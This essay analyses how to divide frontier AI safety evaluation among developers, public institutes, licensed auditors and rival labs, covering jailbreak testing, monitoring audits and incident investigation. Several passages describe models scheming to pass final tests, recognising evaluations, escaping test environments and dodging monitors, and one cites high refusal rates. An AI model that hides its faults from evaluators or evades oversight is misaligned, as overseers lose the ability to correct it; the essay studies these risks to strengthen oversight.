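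A tester with public funding and security clearance still cannot require a developer to fix the problems it finds. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, but it had no power to delay the release until it had tested OpenAI's fix. NIST likewise describes the product improvements that result from CAISI's agreements as voluntary.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model to investigate a systemic risk, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They address developers that withhold access, but officials may still learn little from engineers who answer only the exact question they are asked.

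### When public bodies should do the audit

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mainly American, to determine which tasks governments should keep for themselves. The regimes include the certification of civil aircraft, approval of medical software, audits of company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each one, the paper examines who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

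Public bodies were more involved in audits where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to check, the risk was poorly understood, and other people could suffer serious harm. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

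From these cases the researchers derive a procedure in three steps:

1. Assess how critical each part of the audit is. The more critical it is, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. For less critical parts, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them.
3. Assign each part to a suitable auditor.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could audit companies' governance and security and run black-box tests. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

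This recommendation partly fits the theory of asset specificity, because a public institute can build tools for one developer's systems without needing other buyers. But security and governance audits are just as specific to each company, so private firms may charge a lot for them.

Stein and colleagues point out that they did not measure how effective the nine regimes were. They assumed that a regime works well if the auditor's characteristics suit the industry, so their study shows what governments usually do but offers only indirect evidence that they are right. Even when a public body is formally responsible for an audit, it may not do all the work itself. The FAA left some of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. A public AI auditor should therefore collect at least some of the evidence itself.

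### Licensed verification organisations

Governments without enough testers could license private ones. Kalkar and colleagues describe an independent verification organisation as a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California enacted a voluntary scheme, SB 813, in September 2026. Connecticut will choose up to five organisations for a pilot, and a company that passes their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

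The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. An earlier discussion draft would have had CAISI license the organisations and protected them from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Neither version is law, but if Congress did pass a federal audit requirement, it might replace the one in Illinois. An earlier Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 let developers follow a federal rule instead if its audits were at least substantially equivalent.

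Kalkar and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over access. Before testing, the testing organisation would write a plan stating its question, the version of the system and the evidence it needed. A supervisory body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and if the two sides could not agree, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

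In Grossman and Hart's terms, this would transfer the residual control right over access from the developer to the arbitrator. The evaluator could then prepare a specialised test with less fear that the developer would change the terms. It could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer could not pass by withholding information. The arbitrator would have to decide within days to be useful before a release.

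A finding would apply only to the version and use that the organisation examined. This would prevent a developer from advertising an old result for a new model, but a company that updates its models every few weeks would need frequent reassessments.

### How required audits could fail

Governments can create demand for auditors much faster than anyone can train them. Kalkar and colleagues say that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with developers' own staff and the contractors they already use, and that nobody has yet set up a system for certifying evaluators. The companies in the White House accord nevertheless gave themselves less than a month from the announcement of their deadlines to hire an evaluator. They may turn to large consulting firms that have staff available but little experience with frontier models.

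Illinois has allowed more time by starting its audits in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest licensing each organisation only for the kinds of work it can do and letting several share a job. They would test evaluators' skills by hiding trial cases in the evaluators' ordinary work, much as a developer could plant flaws to check a contractor.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer that promises outsiders at least 20 working days with every new model can therefore fail its audit much more easily than one that promises "appropriate" outside testing, so the law may encourage vague promises.

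Shared minimum standards would help, but regulators could make the problem worse by turning immature tests into a fixed checklist. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating questions that evaluators can already answer reliably from those that still lack a good method, and adding requirements as methods improve. Auditors can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether anyone reads its alarms, but they cannot yet certify that a model will never pursue a harmful goal. A certificate that implied such a guarantee would do more harm than no certificate.

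If developers can choose among licensed organisations, those organisations may compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. A certificate that helps a company in court, as in Connecticut, would make a lenient auditor more attractive. Immunity from lawsuits, as in the federal draft, would protect careless auditors. Having the supervisory body assign the auditors would remove most of this competition.

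A regulator can also punish lenient evaluators by withdrawing their licences. Kalkar and colleagues want the supervisory body to re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. They would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, a rule that American law already applies in part to financial auditors. But the threat of losing a licence is believable only if there are enough other evaluators to take over the work. If there were only two, suspending one would leave every developer dependent on the other, and the regulator might tolerate poor work to avoid that.

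## Dividing the work by task

There are too few qualified evaluators for regulators and developers to contract out every test. They have to decide which tests most need an outside evaluator, and that depends on whether they want to fix a model or let other people judge it.

### Fifty flaws and two teams

Suppose a model and its safeguards have 50 serious flaws. The developer's own team, which has full access and knows the systems, finds 40 of them. An outside team with less access finds 25. Both teams find 20 of the same flaws, so 20 are found only by the in-house team and 5 only by the outside team.

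A developer that could use only one team to repair the model should choose its own, because this would leave 10 flaws unfound instead of 25. But suppose that insiders disclose 40% of the flaws they find and outsiders disclose 80%. The public then learns of 16 flaws from the in-house team and 20 from the outside team, so the outside team is better for assurance even though it finds fewer flaws. The in-house team would be better for assurance only if it disclosed more than half of the flaws it found.

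| Who tests | Flaws the developer can fix | Flaws the public learns of |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | 40 | 16 |
| Outside team | 25 | 20 |
| Both | 45 | About 30 |

The last figure assumes that each team decides independently what to disclose. Adding the outside team gives the developer only 5 more flaws to fix but nearly doubles the number the public hears about. A developer that thinks only about fixing flaws could reasonably conclude that the outside team is poor value.

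The same numbers illustrate the trade-off between access and independence. Suppose the developer offers the outside team deeper access, which would let it find 35 flaws, in return for a broad right to redact. The public gains only if the team can still disclose more than 20 of the 35 flaws, or about 57%. The developer can repair more flaws with the deeper access, however much it redacts.

### Estimating what both teams missed

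Running both teams also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. The outsiders found 20 of the 40 flaws that the in-house team found, or half. If they were equally good at finding the rest, the 25 flaws they found would be half of the total, which would be 40 × 25 / 20 = 50. Together the teams have found 45, which leaves about 5. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

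The method works only if the teams search independently, so that one team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other has found it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose neither team would think to look for 10 of the 50 flaws. The in-house team's 40 finds are then the other 40 flaws, and they include all 25 that the outside team found. The estimate becomes 40 × 25 / 25 = 40, so the teams would conclude that no flaws remain when there are still 10. This is another reason to choose a second team with a different background.

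Teams that look in different places cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If they overlapped on only 10 flaws, the estimate would be 100. This could easily happen, because the insiders and outsiders who searched the Chrome and Firefox browsers found different types of flaw. Estimating each type separately would help. The teams also have to agree on when two jailbreaks are the same flaw, because counting reworded versions separately makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

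Somebody has to see both teams' complete lists of flaws, including those that neither team will publish, to calculate the overlap. A developer could show an outside evaluator its list after the evaluator has finished searching. Showing it earlier would save the evaluator time but make the estimate useless.

### Four questions about each task

The economics of firm boundaries suggests asking how specific a task is to one developer, how much unrecorded knowledge it takes, and how easily someone else can check the result. The need for assurance has to be a separate question, because a developer counting its own costs will tend to ignore it. Nobody has measured how tasks rate on these questions, so the ratings below are judgments based on the theory and on the cases of 2025 and 2026.

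| Task | Specificity | Tacit knowledge | Ease of checking | Need for assurance | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | High | High, mostly insiders' | Low | Medium | In-house, with outside tests and an embedded evaluator for samples |
| Biology and cyber capability tests | Low | High, mostly specialists' | High | High | Shared independent evaluator or government institute |
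| Attacks on public safeguards | Medium | Medium | High for a jailbreak, low for a clean result | Medium | Bounties and contractors for repair, independent evaluator for the launch version |
| Tests of internal monitoring | High | High, mostly insiders' | Low | High | In-house all year, embedded evaluator at intervals |
| Review of the safety case | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Independent evaluator with unredacted documents |
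| Incident investigation | High | High, mostly insiders' | Low | High | In-house response, then an embedded investigation |

### Checks during training

The main reason to test an unfinished model is that the finished one may be better at hiding its faults. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model could pass its final tests if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and nobody understood its reasoning well. Versions saved earlier in training, called checkpoints, might show more evidence of scheming. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain.

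Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders could, so developers should do the routine checks. But a developer has little commercial reason to search for a fault that does not show in the finished product. Outsiders could specialise in studying scheming and spread the cost of their research over several developers.

Apollo describes three kinds of outside check:

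- **Checkpoint tests.** The evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or tests the checkpoints directly.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines what the developer trained the model on and what behaviour it rewarded.
- **Process reviews.** The evaluator reads a log of what went wrong during training and what the developer changed in response.

The log is probably the most worthwhile of the three. A developer that sees alarming reasoning may train the model on examples whose reasoning looks better. Each such repair can be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to make its reasoning look acceptable. A log of these repairs would show how often the developer had made them, and it would reveal fewer secrets than the training data.

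Apollo also separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them, but an evaluator who learns a short secret can remember it. Apollo therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

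These checks can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo intends to carry them out itself and therefore stands to gain if they become standard. But its first step, a fixed set of tests that developers run on their own checkpoints, takes little enough effort that developers can try it without settling the larger argument.

### Biology and cyber capability tests

Outsiders should do more of this work than they do now, because they can reuse most of it across developers and because virologists and professional hackers have the scarcest knowledge it requires. One independent evaluator could serve several developers, with a government institute handling the questions that require classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside tests particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields. Developers would still run inexpensive versions of the tests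 themselves throughout training.

The results are fairly easy to check. The Forum suggests that outsiders rerun tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, which can expose mistakes in how the developer ran or scored them. The outsiders need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Questions about pathogens may test knowledge of general microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may mostly test puzzle-solving. A specialist should review the design before anyone runs the test, while it is still easy to change.

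Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside testing has to protect the privacy of both sides, since an evaluator needs to keep its test questions from the developer. A developer that trained on the questions would spoil the test for every other customer too, so the evaluator has good reason to own them. For hacking tests, the evaluator also has to show that its environment can contain the model.

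### Attacks on public safeguards

Jailbreaks are easy to confirm, so the developer can safely buy them from almost anyone. It should start with its own automated attacks, which are cheap to run, and then use contractors and bounties to find jailbreaks those attacks miss.

A test that finds no flaws needs a more trustworthy tester than one that finds some. An independent evaluator or government institute should attack the version that the developer will release, and should publish how long it searched, what it tried and how many planted flaws it found. Released models need less assurance than internal systems because outsiders can keep testing them, provided that developers don't ban anyone for doing so.

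### Tests of internal monitoring

Developers change their internal systems constantly, so they need their own staff to attack the monitors all year. An ordinary contractor is probably the worst choice for this task because of the risk of hold-up.

The public cannot test these systems, so in-house work alone provides almost no assurance. An embedded evaluator should attack them for a few weeks at regular intervals, as David Rein did at Anthropic. The in-house team could repeat the evaluator's attacks after each repair, and the evaluator could check a sample of the repairs on the next visit.

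### Review of the safety case

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that the risk from a model is acceptable. Insiders have to write it because they have the evidence. Most of what the case rests on is secret but can be written down, so an outsider who is given access can review it mainly by reading.

The Forum lists mistakes that such a reviewer might catch. A developer may treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, cite only the results that support its conclusion, or overestimate how hard an attack would be. But the Forum warns that documents describe how systems are meant to work, so a reviewer learns little from them about performance under stress. So the reviewer also needs the embedded evaluator's findings and the right to question staff.

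The developer's internal critics should send their own assessment, unaltered, to the reviewer. Because an outsider judges the company's whole argument in this review, it matters more here than in any other task that the developer cannot replace the evaluator for reaching a verdict it dislikes.

### Incident investigation

After an incident, the developer's staff have to stop the harm immediately, because only they have the access and knowledge to do it. Investigating the cause is harder to assign, because the people who know most may be the ones who made the mistake, and outsiders would need weeks to learn the systems. Embedded evaluators who already know the company are the best available compromise.

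Somebody other than the managers should decide what the investigation covers. When OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry, it left out what outsiders most needed to understand, its own failure to stop the agents. A board committee could set the scope, or a regulator where one exists. If a contractor built the test, the investigators need the contractor's records as well. They also need copies of the logs that the models could not have altered.

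Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when one of their main assumptions stops being true. Under such a rule, a serious escape from a test environment would suspend any earlier finding that the environment was secure, which would give the developer a good reason to help the investigators finish.

### How this differs from published proposals

The Frontier Model Forum lets developers choose their mix of outside work and advises them to consider how close the model is to a danger threshold and what expertise they lack. This advice is reasonable for repair, but the Forum's report covers assessments of models and their safeguards, not wider auditing, so it gives little guidance on checking whether a company's staff would notice a rogue agent.

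Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence each level justifies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine more of the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the top two are not yet feasible.

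Readers can use the levels to judge how far to trust an audit, and the levels fit well with a division by task. A biology test might be useful at the first level, while a test of internal monitoring would need at least the second. But Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company from isolated parts, which is a real risk when the work is divided. One evaluator might approve the classifiers and another the monitoring, without either noticing that the classifiers are switched off for employees. Whoever reviews the safety case should be responsible for finding such gaps.

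*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unsolved problems and names who is best placed to work on each, including developers, regulators and outside evaluators. It separates problems on which scientists disagree from those where companies do not follow known good practice. Outside evaluators can already check whether companies follow known practice. But where scientists disagree, such as on how to tell whether a model is scheming, choosing the right evaluator cannot make up for the lack of a good test.

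### Testing by rivals

A rival developer has the skill and equipment to test a frontier model, and it does not need to be paid. In an exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, with some safeguards relaxed. It found the tests straightforward to run, which suggests that rivals can arrange such testing with little effort when they ask for no special access to internal systems.

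The comparisons were harder to interpret. The Claude models did better than OpenAI's when users tried to talk them into breaking the operator's instructions, but this was no surprise, because OpenAI's testers had developed those attacks against OpenAI's own models. In one jailbreak test, Claude had seemed weaker until OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

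According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. The tests may therefore have done more to provide assurance than to help OpenAI fix its models, though OpenAI found some of Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as whistleblowing, useful. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to Briefly's article of the same title.

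OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed on a successor in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding agreement that would have covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. This promise would have made it harder to copy a rival's model by training on its answers, but it could also have left a tester without the records to defend a disputed finding.

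*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal lapsed for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that liability would discourage such agreements, because a developer that released a model after a rival's written warning would create evidence against itself. This is plausible, but a written warning from any other evaluator would create the same problem.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk wants rivals to review frontier models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Reviewing unreleased models would be more useful than the 2025 exchange but much harder to arrange, because each company would have to show its closest competitor what it was about to sell.

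Two companies that test each other have a reason to go easy, because either can retaliate for a harsh review. Three or more could reduce this problem by testing in a circle, so that no company reviews its own reviewer. Rivals are most useful for testing public models, where they can attack safeguards and try alignment tests that the developer did not think of. They should not examine a competitor's training, monitoring or incidents, because that is where they would learn the most and the developer would have the strongest reason to hide things.

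Developers may find it easier to agree on standards than on tests. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards would let evaluators reuse more of their work. But companies that write their own standards may leave out the tests they expect to fail.

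### The case against relying on evaluators

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think outside evaluation does more harm than good. Their main objection is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks a model is dangerous. If an evaluator finds no proof of danger, the developer releases the model. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. The critics conclude that developers should have to prove that their models are safe and should stop if they can't. Instead, charities and taxpayers pay to look for evidence of danger, on terms that the developers set.

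They also think that evaluation gives false comfort. An official may trust a clean result from a careless search as much as one from a careful search. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models which recognise tests make this worse. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

False comfort could increase the total risk. Suppose outside testing removes 20% of the danger from each release, but the reassurance leads developers to release 30% more models. The total danger then rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Nobody has measured either effect. The critics add that the people and money used for evaluation could have gone into campaigning for legal limits on AI.

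Abolishing outside evaluation would not shift the burden of proof to developers. Where no law stops a release, the developer would release the model based only on its own assurances, and the public would know less. Outside evaluators have also given people reasons to worry, such as UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk report.

Evaluators may also help stricter laws pass, because legislators can more easily require a test that already exists. A 1938 American law made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and a 1962 law made them prove that it worked. But public anger over drug disasters did much to bring about both laws, so the history also supports the critics' view that testing methods alone do not create legal limits.

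The objection that testing gives false comfort is strongest against capability tests, because people can mistake a low score for permission to release the model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating what they could not test and by never calling a model safe. UK AISI already says that it does not aim to declare models safe. Developers could also announce before testing which results would stop a release.

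Reviews of safety cases are less open to the objection because they can require the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. If the reviewer cannot tell whether it is, the developer fails the review. The reviewer cannot enforce that result, so someone with the power to stop the release, such as a board or a government, has to be willing to use it.
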